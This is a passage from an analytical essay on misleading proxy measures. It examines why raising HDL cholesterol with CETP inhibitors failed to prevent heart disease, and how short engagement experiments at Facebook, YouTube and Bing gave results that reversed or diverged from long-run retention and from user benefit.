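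The later drugs also provided little evidence that higher HDL is protective. Dalcetrapib is the cleanest test because it raised HDL without changing LDL and barely affected blood pressure. Armitage and colleagues estimate that, if HDL is protective, the rise should have cut coronary disease by about 11% during the trial, but the largest reduction within the confidence interval was 7%. They still call the result inconclusive, partly because the patients had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina and may have been less likely to benefit from changes in cholesterol.

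Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain away. The drug raised HDL by about 60 mg/dl, a difference associated with roughly 60% less coronary disease in observational studies, but the trial's confidence interval extended to a reduction of at most 9%.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* (2014) argues that a side effect is very unlikely to explain the increase in deaths with torcetrapib. If the old view of cholesterol had been right, higher HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and lower LDL by another 25%. A side effect would have had to cancel both reductions and then raise deaths by 25%. But this argument assumes that HDL is protective. If most of the expected benefit never existed, a much smaller side effect could explain the increase. The evidence therefore fits a combination of the two explanations, in which a bypass removed the benefit and a side effect caused the harm.

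### Why anacetrapib worked

Anacetrapib doubled HDL and prevented heart attacks, but its effect on LDL is enough to account for the benefit. Across trials of LDL-lowering drugs, each fall of 1 mmol/L reduces cardiovascular events by about 22%. The most accurate measurements in REVEAL, from a subgroup of patients, showed a fall in LDL of 0.28 mmol/L, which predicts a reduction of 1 − 0.78^0.28, or about 7%. Cholesterol in all particles other than HDL fell by 0.44 mmol/L, which predicts a reduction of 10%. The actual reduction was 9%, so the doubling of HDL seems to have added little.

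The 41% fall in LDL in the table comes from a routine test, which showed a drop of 0.68 mmol/L. A drop of that size would have predicted a 16% reduction in events. But CETP inhibitors make common LDL tests less accurate when LDL is already low. One such test, the Friedewald formula, takes total cholesterol and subtracts HDL cholesterol and an estimate of VLDL cholesterol based on triglycerides. Blocking CETP leaves more triglyceride in VLDL for each unit of cholesterol, so the formula probably subtracts too much. The drug therefore bypasses LDL to a small extent, because some of the measured fall is an effect on the test.

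The same reasoning may explain evacetrapib's failure. Armitage and colleagues estimate from the fall in apolipoprotein B that evacetrapib should have reduced events by about 9%, which is at the limit of the trial's confidence interval. A somewhat smaller benefit would be more consistent with the trial's result, especially as the trial ended after about as much follow-up as it took for anacetrapib's benefit to begin to appear in REVEAL.

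### How inherited variants test a proxy

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences as a natural experiment. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL should, on average, smoke, eat and exercise much like people who do not. Disease can't change which variant someone inherited, although it can change their cholesterol levels. If HDL protects the heart, carriers should have fewer heart attacks, and researchers can calculate how many fewer.

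Voight and colleagues used a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry it, and their HDL is higher by 0.14 mmol/L, or 0.29 standard deviations. In observational data, the odds ratio for a heart attack is 0.62 per standard deviation increase in HDL. If HDL were as protective as those data suggest, the odds ratio for carriers would be 0.62^0.29 = 0.87. The researchers compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio for carriers of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

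We divide the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.29 to express the ratio per standard deviation of HDL. This gives an odds ratio of about 0.97, compared with 0.62 in the observational data.

A single variant might be unusual, so Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants that affect HDL but not LDL or triglycerides into a genetic score. They built a similar score from 13 variants that affect only LDL, to check that the method could detect a cause that researchers already accepted.

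| Odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation | LDL | HDL |
|---|---|---|
| In observational studies | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) |
| From the inherited variants | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |

The genetic effect of LDL is larger than the observational one, probably because inherited differences last a lifetime. The HDL result rules out an effect as large as 0.62 but not a moderate one.

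Drug trials support the genetic evidence on LDL. In an interview titled *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, a professor of public health who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, points out that lowering LDL through five different pathways has prevented cardiovascular disease. Getting the same result through different pathways strongly supports a proxy, because it suggests that the benefit does not depend much on how someone changes the proxy.

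### The assumptions behind the method

Mendelian randomisation needs a genetic variant that affects the proxy, is unrelated to other causes of the disease, and affects the disease only through the proxy. Researchers can check the first condition directly and look for violations of the others, but they can't prove that the variant has no other path to the disease. Voight and colleagues found no link between the endothelial lipase variant and LDL, triglycerides, blood pressure, body weight or diabetes.

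Ignoring the last condition can give the wrong answer. Of 15 genetic regions that affect HDL, six, including the CETP gene, contained variants that raised HDL and lowered the risk of heart attack. But the variants in all six also affected LDL or triglycerides, so they can't show that HDL was responsible.

A later study of the same gene in China, by Millwood and colleagues, helps separate the effects of HDL and LDL cholesterol. Armitage and colleagues report that among its 151,217 participants, variants that reduced CETP activity raised HDL but did not lower LDL. These variants had no clear effect on vascular disease (odds ratio 0.97, 0.91 to 1.04). In Europeans, CETP variants that also lower LDL reduce risk.

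Some genetic evidence, however, suggests that HDL may protect against coronary disease independently of LDL and triglycerides. *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* (Burgess, Freitag and colleagues, 2014) estimated the separate effect of each fat using 185 variants, including many that affect several fats at once. This approach uses more of the data, but it assumes that the variants have no important effects outside the three fats in the model. A small protective effect would be compatible with the trials, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the evacetrapib results.

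### Whether HDL's function matters more than its quantity

Some researchers reply that HDL cholesterol is the wrong measurement. It is the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles at one moment, but protection may depend on how quickly the particles remove cholesterol from the arteries. The amount could rise because more cholesterol is entering the particles or because less is leaving them.

*HDL Is Not Dead Yet* (2022) describes a rare variant in SCARB1, the gene for a receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL. Carriers have high HDL and more coronary disease, as one would expect if cholesterol stayed in the blood instead of reaching the liver. But the review also describes people with a faulty copy of ABCA1, a gene that cells need to load cholesterol onto HDL. They have low HDL and no extra coronary disease, which is hard to reconcile with the view that carrying cholesterol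 from cells to the liver protects the heart.

Particle size may also matter. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* (2025) reviews genetic studies that link larger HDL particles to higher risk and medium-sized ones to lower risk. Another candidate measure is how well a person's HDL draws cholesterol out of cells in a laboratory test. HDL from people with coronary disease does this less well. Voight and colleagues point out that such measures need the same causal testing as HDL cholesterol, because they too could correlate with disease without affecting it.

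### What genetic evidence could have predicted

The study by Voight and colleagues appeared in May 2012, more than five years after ILLUMINATE stopped. Earlier genetic evidence was weak. In 2000, a Danish study of about 9,000 people found that CETP variants linked to higher HDL did not reduce heart disease, but only 698 participants had the disease. This result could have made researchers less confident in torcetrapib, but it was not a firm reason to abandon it.

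A genetic study as large as the one in 2012 would have suggested that torcetrapib's benefit would be small, because such studies test whether HDL affects heart attacks. But it would not have predicted the deaths, since an inherited variant doesn't show what a particular drug does to the adrenal glands. The useful warning came from short trials in patients, which had already shown that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, as Nurmohamed and colleagues note. Two trials that measured the thickness of neck arteries found no overall benefit, but they ran alongside ILLUMINATE and their results came out after it had closed.

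The genetic evidence was more useful for evacetrapib, whose trial enrolled patients in 2012 and 2013. It implied that the investigators should expect little benefit from a large rise in HDL and plan for a small fall in LDL to produce a modest benefit slowly.

Genetic evidence that a particle causes disease does not guarantee that lowering it with a drug will help patients, either. Genetic studies have long indicated that lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, causes heart disease. In Voight and colleagues' data, a variant that raises it was associated with a 72% higher risk of heart attack. Yet in November 2026 the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% without the expected cardiovascular benefit. The trial had enrolled 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease. Ray still considers lipoprotein(a)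 a cause, and suggests that treatment may need to last longer or may help only some patients. The effect of having less of a harmful particle for life can differ from the effect of lowering it for a few years after the damage has begun.

### Obicetrapib and the PREVAIL trial

Drug developers now use CETP inhibitors to lower LDL rather than raise HDL. In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommended a new CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, for people whose LDL remains too high on other treatment. The European Commission then gave the drug its first approval anywhere, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). The developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, reports that obicetrapib lowers LDL by up to 40%, with side effects comparable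 to those of a placebo. The agency lists high blood pressure among the drug's most common side effects.

The approval is based on LDL, and the company must later submit the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that counts cardiovascular events. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date for interim results. If the trial does not stop then, the company expects to complete it by the end of 2027.

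Company executives have called the trends so far encouraging, because patients had fewer events than expected in the second year. But those figures combine the drug and placebo groups, so the reason could be that obicetrapib works or that the patients were healthier than the investigators had assumed. In an early trial, obicetrapib raised HDL by 157%, more than any earlier CETP inhibitor. If its benefit in PREVAIL is much larger than the fall in LDL would predict, that would therefore be a reason to reconsider whether raising HDL helps.

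## Engagement gains that reversed in long experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Bing

Unlike drug developers, online platforms can test a change on millions of randomly chosen people and read the first results within days. But they too must wait months or years to see the outcome they want, which is that people keep coming back. At Facebook and YouTube, some changes that raised activity in the first weeks lowered it later, and others did the opposite. At Bing, worse search results made people search more but visit less often.

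### How platforms tune a feed with short experiments

Social media feeds and video sites rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Models estimate how likely a user is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each item. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and reports that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms. Some are quality terms, which score the item itself regardless of who is looking at it. For example, a quality term might lower the ranking of clickbait, which uses headlines that exaggerate or withhold information to attract clicks.

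Engineers usually test a change to the formula on a small share of users for one or two weeks. If the numbers look promising, a launch review decides whether everyone gets the change, as *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), so they can't wait long for each one.

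Clicks and time spent are proxies for long-run retention. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) writes that the leaders of these companies care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of daily users, and would give up a lot of engagement to increase retention.

Retention is hard to measure in a short test because it responds slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Retention is also noisy. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that running a test longer hardly narrowed the confidence interval for visits per user. New users kept joining the test, but visits also varied more between users,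 which roughly offset the precision gained from the larger sample.

Engagement is a good proxy most of the time. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead of one ranked by engagement. Over three months, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted had rarely seen reversals. Reversals are more likely when a change affects the quality of what people see, because a click mostly reflects how good an item looked beforehand. Cunningham compares this to selling apples based on their looks rather than their taste, which would fill shops with beautiful but bland apples.

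### Facebook's minimal integrity holdout

Facebook randomly chose a group of users and ranked their feeds with fewer quality terms. It called this group the minimal integrity holdout, using "integrity" to mean its work against spam, misinformation and similar problems. Removing the terms against clickbait and ad farms (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements) had the biggest effects.

After one month, these users were more active on most measures, and Facebook had shown them about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They give no figure for the later fall, so it is unclear whether the fall was larger than the early gain.

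The early gain looks like a bypass. Clicks are usually a sign of a worthwhile feed because people click on things they expect to enjoy and are often right, but a misleading headline gets the click without the enjoyment. A pure bypass would have left these users about as active as everyone else in the long run. Instead they became less active, which suggests that they learned to expect less from their feeds and opened them less often. This would be a changed link, because early activity no longer led to the lasting use it normally predicts.

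A simple calculation shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose that tempting headlines raise activity by 1% at once, while lost trust eventually lowers it by 1.2%, with half of that loss in the first month. After t months the net effect, in per cent, is

1 − 1.2 × (1 − 2^(−t)).

This gives +0.65% after half a month, +0.4% after one month, zero after about 2.6 months and −0.2% in the long run. A team that tested the change for two weeks would see a clear gain.

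A change in the mix of users could produce the same numbers even if no user learned anything. Suppose instead that clickbait permanently raises the activity of frequent visitors by 1% and lowers that of occasional visitors by 5%. If frequent visitors account for 90% of activity in the first month, the overall effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4%. If their share later falls to 80%, the effect becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2%. This would be an input shift, and an analyst with separate results for the two groups could have predicted the reversal.

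Random assignment does not rule this out, because it makes the two groups alike at the start but can't stop the whole user population from changing over two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many very active users and miss users who don't visit during the test. Still, this bias should be smaller after a month than after a week, and a fall from 90% to 80% would be a big change for an established platform.

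The comparison may also have changed. Sigerson and colleagues point out that engineers often keep updating one side of a long experiment. If Facebook improved its quality terms during the two years, the holdout users may have fallen behind partly because everyone else's feed got better.

Facebook could have tested these explanations by reporting the results separately for frequent and occasional visitors, and by restoring the quality terms for some of the holdout users. If those users had learned to distrust their feeds, their activity would have recovered only gradually. Without such results, user learning is only a plausible explanation. It fits Facebook's other experiments, in most of which, according to Cunningham, demoting clickbait, links to ad farms and copied content increased retention in the long run.

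Engineers who knew of those experiments could have predicted the direction of the two-year result. But Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. Meta still runs what it calls integrity holdouts, but these are different. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company temporarily leaves up a small sample of rule-breaking content to measure the effect of removing the rest.

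### YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos

YouTube began ranking videos lower if it considered them "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow, whom John Doerr quotes in a book about setting goals.

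Until 2012 YouTube optimised for clicks, a worse proxy than watch time because it rewarded misleading thumbnails. When YouTube began to count watch time as well, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Watch time helps identify videos that people click on and leave at once, but not videos that they watch to the end and then regret.

The early loss therefore suggests that some of the previous watch time was a bypass. The recovery may have happened because viewers learned that the site had become more worth visiting, or because the recommender, which trains on what people watch, needed some weeks to find good replacements for the demoted videos. Zito and colleagues list both user learning and system learning among the reasons why short-run and long-run effects differ, and Goodrow's figures fit either explanation. A change in the mix of viewers is less likely here than in the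 Facebook case, because it had three months to develop rather than two years.

### Fewer notifications on Facebook

In another Facebook experiment, which lasted more than a year, the company sent users only the notifications it considered relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. They do not give the size of either effect.

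Notifications make a bypass easy because they can bring people to an app without improving it. An expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, 7-day engagement will rise, but the team can't conclude from the past experiments that 60-day engagement will rise too.

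Clicks on notifications also include visits that would have happened anyway. Instagram's engineers stopped choosing notifications by predicted clicks and instead chose those they expected to add the most activity. Meta (2022) reports that they sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* now lists separate predictions of whether a user wants a notification and whether it will lead them to open the app.

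Removing a bypass explains why sending fewer notifications might do no harm, but not why time spent on Facebook eventually rose. The most likely reason is that people pay more attention to notifications once most of them are relevant, which would mean the link itself had changed. But the published result is an average, so it cannot show whether the same people changed their behaviour or the mix of frequent and occasional users shifted.

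### Bing's ranking bug

Microsoft's executives judged Bing partly by its share of searches and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again because the results were useless, and clicked on more advertisements because these were now relatively helpful.

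The number of queries in a month is a product of three terms:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

A session is a run of searches that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. More sessions per user suggest that people like the search engine. More queries per session often mean that they are struggling to find what they want, although fewer can mean that they have given up. Because the total number of queries combines both measures, Bing made sessions per user a key measure in its experiments.

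The Bing bug is the clearest bypass of the five cases. The mix of users cannot explain the extra searches, because Bing assigned people to the two versions at random and the bug directly caused the increase. Kohavi and colleagues report no long-run results for this bug, so there is no evidence of learning. They argue that users would eventually have left, just as a shop can raise its prices and earn more until its customers go elsewhere.

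### Bing's deliberately worse results

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a longer experiment. For 47 days in early 2011, Microsoft showed about half of 2.2 million users results from an older, less accurate ranking model. Almost every query had at least one difference in its top ten results, but many kept the same top three, so most people noticed little.

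Users shown the worse search results made over 2% more queries per session on the first day and about 1% more for the first two weeks. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, and the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks.

The three-day rise in sessions was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues show that results often seem to follow a trend in the first days of an experiment, even when both groups use an identical product. They also found no Microsoft experiment in which novelty, or the time users need to adjust to a change, had turned a significant effect into a significant opposite one. The firmer result is that people made more queries per session but came back for fewer sessions, which means that two measures moved in opposite directions rather than that one measure reversed.

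To see how people adapted, Song and colleagues identified about 450 queries for which the older model's top three results were much worse. They then selected users who first made one of these queries after the third week, 5,134 with the older model and 5,287 with the normal one. The two groups had behaved alike until then. Afterwards, users of the older model made more distinct queries than the control group for about a week as they tried to reword their searches, and later made fewer. They had about 5% fewer daily sessions in the first few days, and the gap grew to as much as 20%.

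Users also moved to easier searches. Navigational queries, such as typing "facebook" to reach Facebook, became up to 40% more common than in the control group. This is good evidence of learning, because people were adjusting their searches to what the search engine could still do. They may have taken harder questions to a competitor, but Bing's records can't show whether they did.

The researchers chose these users by what they searched for, which the older model could have influenced. Anyone who had given up on Bing before the fourth week could not be in the sample. But their absence would have left the more patient users in the group that got worse search results, so it probably made the fall in sessions look smaller than it was.

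Comparing all 2.2 million users avoids the problem. Those with the older model were active on 0.3% fewer days than the control group, but the time between their first and last active days was about the same. They therefore visited less often without leaving altogether, so a change in who remained is unlikely to explain the result.

Other Microsoft experiments provide more direct evidence that bad experiences change people's habits. Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking two groups of users after a 47-day experiment ended and both groups returned to the same version. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. After another bug, which had given people a very bad experience, the difference had not fully disappeared after three months. Since everyone was now using the same product, the remaining difference came from the users themselves. In the 47-day case, the cause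 was probably habit, because people who had left for good would not have returned within three weeks.

A better short-run proxy would have revealed the problem at Bing immediately. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds, and this success rate dropped as soon as the results got worse. They also trained a model to predict whether a regular user would visit more or less often in the following week. The model was about as accurate as chance when it used only past session counts, but it was right 72% of the time when it also used clicks, session lengths and other signs of how well the searches had gone.

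### Lasting use as a proxy for benefit

Return visits are themselves a proxy for whether people benefit. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote both workshop papers, argues in the interview with Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. This is reasonable, especially for a search engine, where switching to a competitor is easy, but less convincing where people return out of habit or because their friends are there.

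Retention can also diverge from benefit to users, just as clicks can diverge from retention. Cunningham reports that demoting clickbait usually increases retention, but that demoting nudity, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics often reduces it. A platform that optimised for retention alone might therefore show people more abuse. Facebook's two-year result is good evidence that the quality terms kept people using Facebook, but weaker evidence that those people were better off.

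Asking users to rate content does not solve the problem, because people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Surveys about general satisfaction or well-being come closer to measuring what designers should care about, but Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom move the answers enough for a typical experiment to detect.

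## Facebook's 2018 change to rank by comments and shares

Publishers, politicians and other producers also adapt to a ranking formula by learning which posts reach a large audience and making more of them. In January 2018 Facebook began favouring posts it expected to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Publishers and political parties later told the company that the change pushed them towards more negative posts. The evidence that they changed what they posted is mostly their own testimony, but studies of other changes to Facebook's ranking show that newspapers adapt.

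### Why Facebook made the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

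Internal documents also record a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook therefore wanted comments to serve as a proxy for both well-being and continued use.

### How staff chose the weights

Facebook staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz describes their work in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article that uses files disclosed by the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen. Staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result.

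| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz instead give 5 points for an ordinary reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant one, but the two accounts agree on the other point values. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

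A five-word insult to a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. A post that made 1,000 strangers argue would earn 9,000 points, while one that drew comments from 20 friends would earn 600 if friends' comments counted in full. The multipliers reflected the survey's finding that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, but enough strangers could still outweigh a few friends.

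Facebook gave a comment the same points whether or not it was friendly. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the study seemed limited because it did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The experiments with extra feedback also measured the effects of comments before Facebook gave them so much weight.

### How comments may have lost their meaning

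The early results were mostly good. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell according to Hagey and Horwitz, but rose according to a 2019 internal note that Metz describes. But in April 2018 staff had found that the change was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and in surveys that summer many users said that their feeds had got worse.

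The change could have weakened the link between comments and meaningful conversation in two stages. First, posts that provoked arguments would reach more people, even if producers didn't change what they posted. Producers would then notice which posts did well and make more like them. As arguments made up a growing share of all comments, the average comment would become a weaker sign of meaningful conversation.

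This would be a bypass by other people, like breeding cobras to collect a bounty. If Facebook had recorded whether each comment was hostile, an analyst could have described the same change as an input shift in which hostile comments became more common. Old data might then have shown how little hostile comments were worth, but not how many more of them producers would provoke.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13%, so it had a reason to want the formula changed. But in November a Facebook analysis found that links to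 BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. This correlation suggests that publishers gained traffic from negativity, but not that they had become more negative.

In an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. These accounts are self-reported, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning.

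### What outside studies found

Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender checked the Polish claims for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. He found that a mix of positive and negative posts seemed to do well before 2018, while negative posts were more likely to get many shares afterward. But one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report did not name the party that claimed to have changed, and Batorski looked only at official pages, so his analysis neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

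In the United States, researchers compared local party pages on Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. This makes a general rise in political interest a less likely explanation. One of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Engagement measures how audiences responded, so it could have risen even if the parties had not changed what they posted.

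Better evidence of adaptation comes from July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had reduced the weight of comments and shares for political content. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared the political slant of American newspapers' Facebook posts with that of the print headlines for the same articles, counting phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap in slant between post and headline was 0.71 units larger, on average, for each additional unit of slant in the headline. In the three weeks afterwards, it was 0.41 units larger.

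Average views per post fell by about a quarter, but the share of viewers who engaged hardly changed. A sudden change in readers' tastes is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Shen also found no similar effect around randomly chosen dates without an announcement.

Posts became closer to print, but not necessarily less slanted. Posts about articles with slanted print headlines kept more of that slant after the announcement, and so became more slanted relative to other posts. Shen's results are good evidence that newspapers write posts with the algorithm in mind, but weaker evidence that giving comments less weight makes newspapers more moderate. In Shen's economic model, the algorithm accounts for about 90% of the extra slant online, but this estimate depends on assumptions about how readers and editors behave.

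Producers can also adapt in ways that designers want. Facebook changed its ranking in 2013 and 2014 to show more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, by Garz and Szucs, uses print editions to estimate what German newspapers would have posted without these changes. They found that the newspapers posted about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook.

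### Facebook's reply

Facebook told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", because its ranking already used likes, comments and shares. It also said it had tested several versions before launch. Its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Another representative, Dani Lever, argued that Facebook was not the main cause of polarisation, because polarisation was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular.

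These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they do not address whether producers changed their posts to suit the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that some did. He said of any optimisation that "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

### Later changes to the formula

Facebook gradually reduced the weight of angry reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that each reaction emoji counted for five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

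After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not give the size of these effects. Activity may have stayed the same partly because angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes.

Facebook's formula also included a term that favoured posts people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020 the company removed this term for posts about civic and health topics, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. The internal document *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* refers to "proven effects on misinformation" but gives no figure. It adds that in many countries at risk of violence, the software for identifying civic posts missed many, so staff wanted to test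 removing the term for all posts.

Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change more widely. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing it, he was open to a test but would not launch the change if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions as Facebook measured them. That condition is a poor way to judge a repair to a proxy, because if some comments come from provocation, a successful repair should reduce the number of comments.

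The Washington Times (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that when Facebook demoted all posts on sensitive topics, news publishers lost views and more users complained about misinformation. The company then chose the milder demotion of political content that Shen studied.

### Comparing engagement with what Twitter users wanted

Engagement can be a poor guide to what people want even if producers never adapt. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the combined tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

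Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful proxy for users' stated preferences across all tweets, but a misleading one for political tweets.

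Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets than Twitter's ranking, but the drop in partisan tweets came mainly from leaving out the user's political opponents. If designers want people to hear from the other side, stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy.

The audit compared two ways of choosing from tweets that people had already written, so it did not test whether people had changed what they wrote in response to the algorithm. If they had learned to write angrier tweets, both feeds would contain more of them. Milli and colleagues point out that their results could then understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

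### Why small experiments miss producers' adaptation

The same problem affects ordinary experiments on platforms. Suppose a new ranking gives provocative posts twice the reach of ordinary ones. If a platform tests the ranking on 1% of users, a provocative post gains only about 1% in total reach relative to an ordinary one, which is too little for most producers to notice. Once everyone has the new ranking, a provocative post reaches twice as many people as an ordinary one, and producers have a strong reason to change what they post.

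Suppose they respond by making 30% of their posts provocative. The table shows how much of each user's feed would then be provocative.

| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test before launch | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Holdout after producers adapt | 30% | 46% | 16 points |

The launch's full effect is a rise from 10% to 46%, or 36 points. The test before launch captures less than a quarter of that rise. A holdout kept on the old ranking captures less than half, because its users also see the extra provocative posts. Long holdouts can therefore miss much of the effect of producers' behavior, even when they detect that users have learned to distrust their feeds, as in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

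Facebook tested its new metric on a subset of users before launching it. For a later experiment on reshares, staff planned to divide 4% of users in the chosen countries among three changes and a control group for one month. Such tests can measure how a formula selects from existing posts, but they are less useful for measuring how producers respond, because they affect only part of each producer's audience. To measure that response, a platform could change the ranking for a whole country or language, so that local producers' entire audience is affected. Researchers can also compare producers' posts with something the ranking should not affect, as Shen did with print headlines.

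### A model of creators competing for engagement

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond to a ranking. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality (q) and in tricks such as clickbait or offensive language (g). Both raise engagement, but tricks take the creator less effort and are unpleasant for the user.

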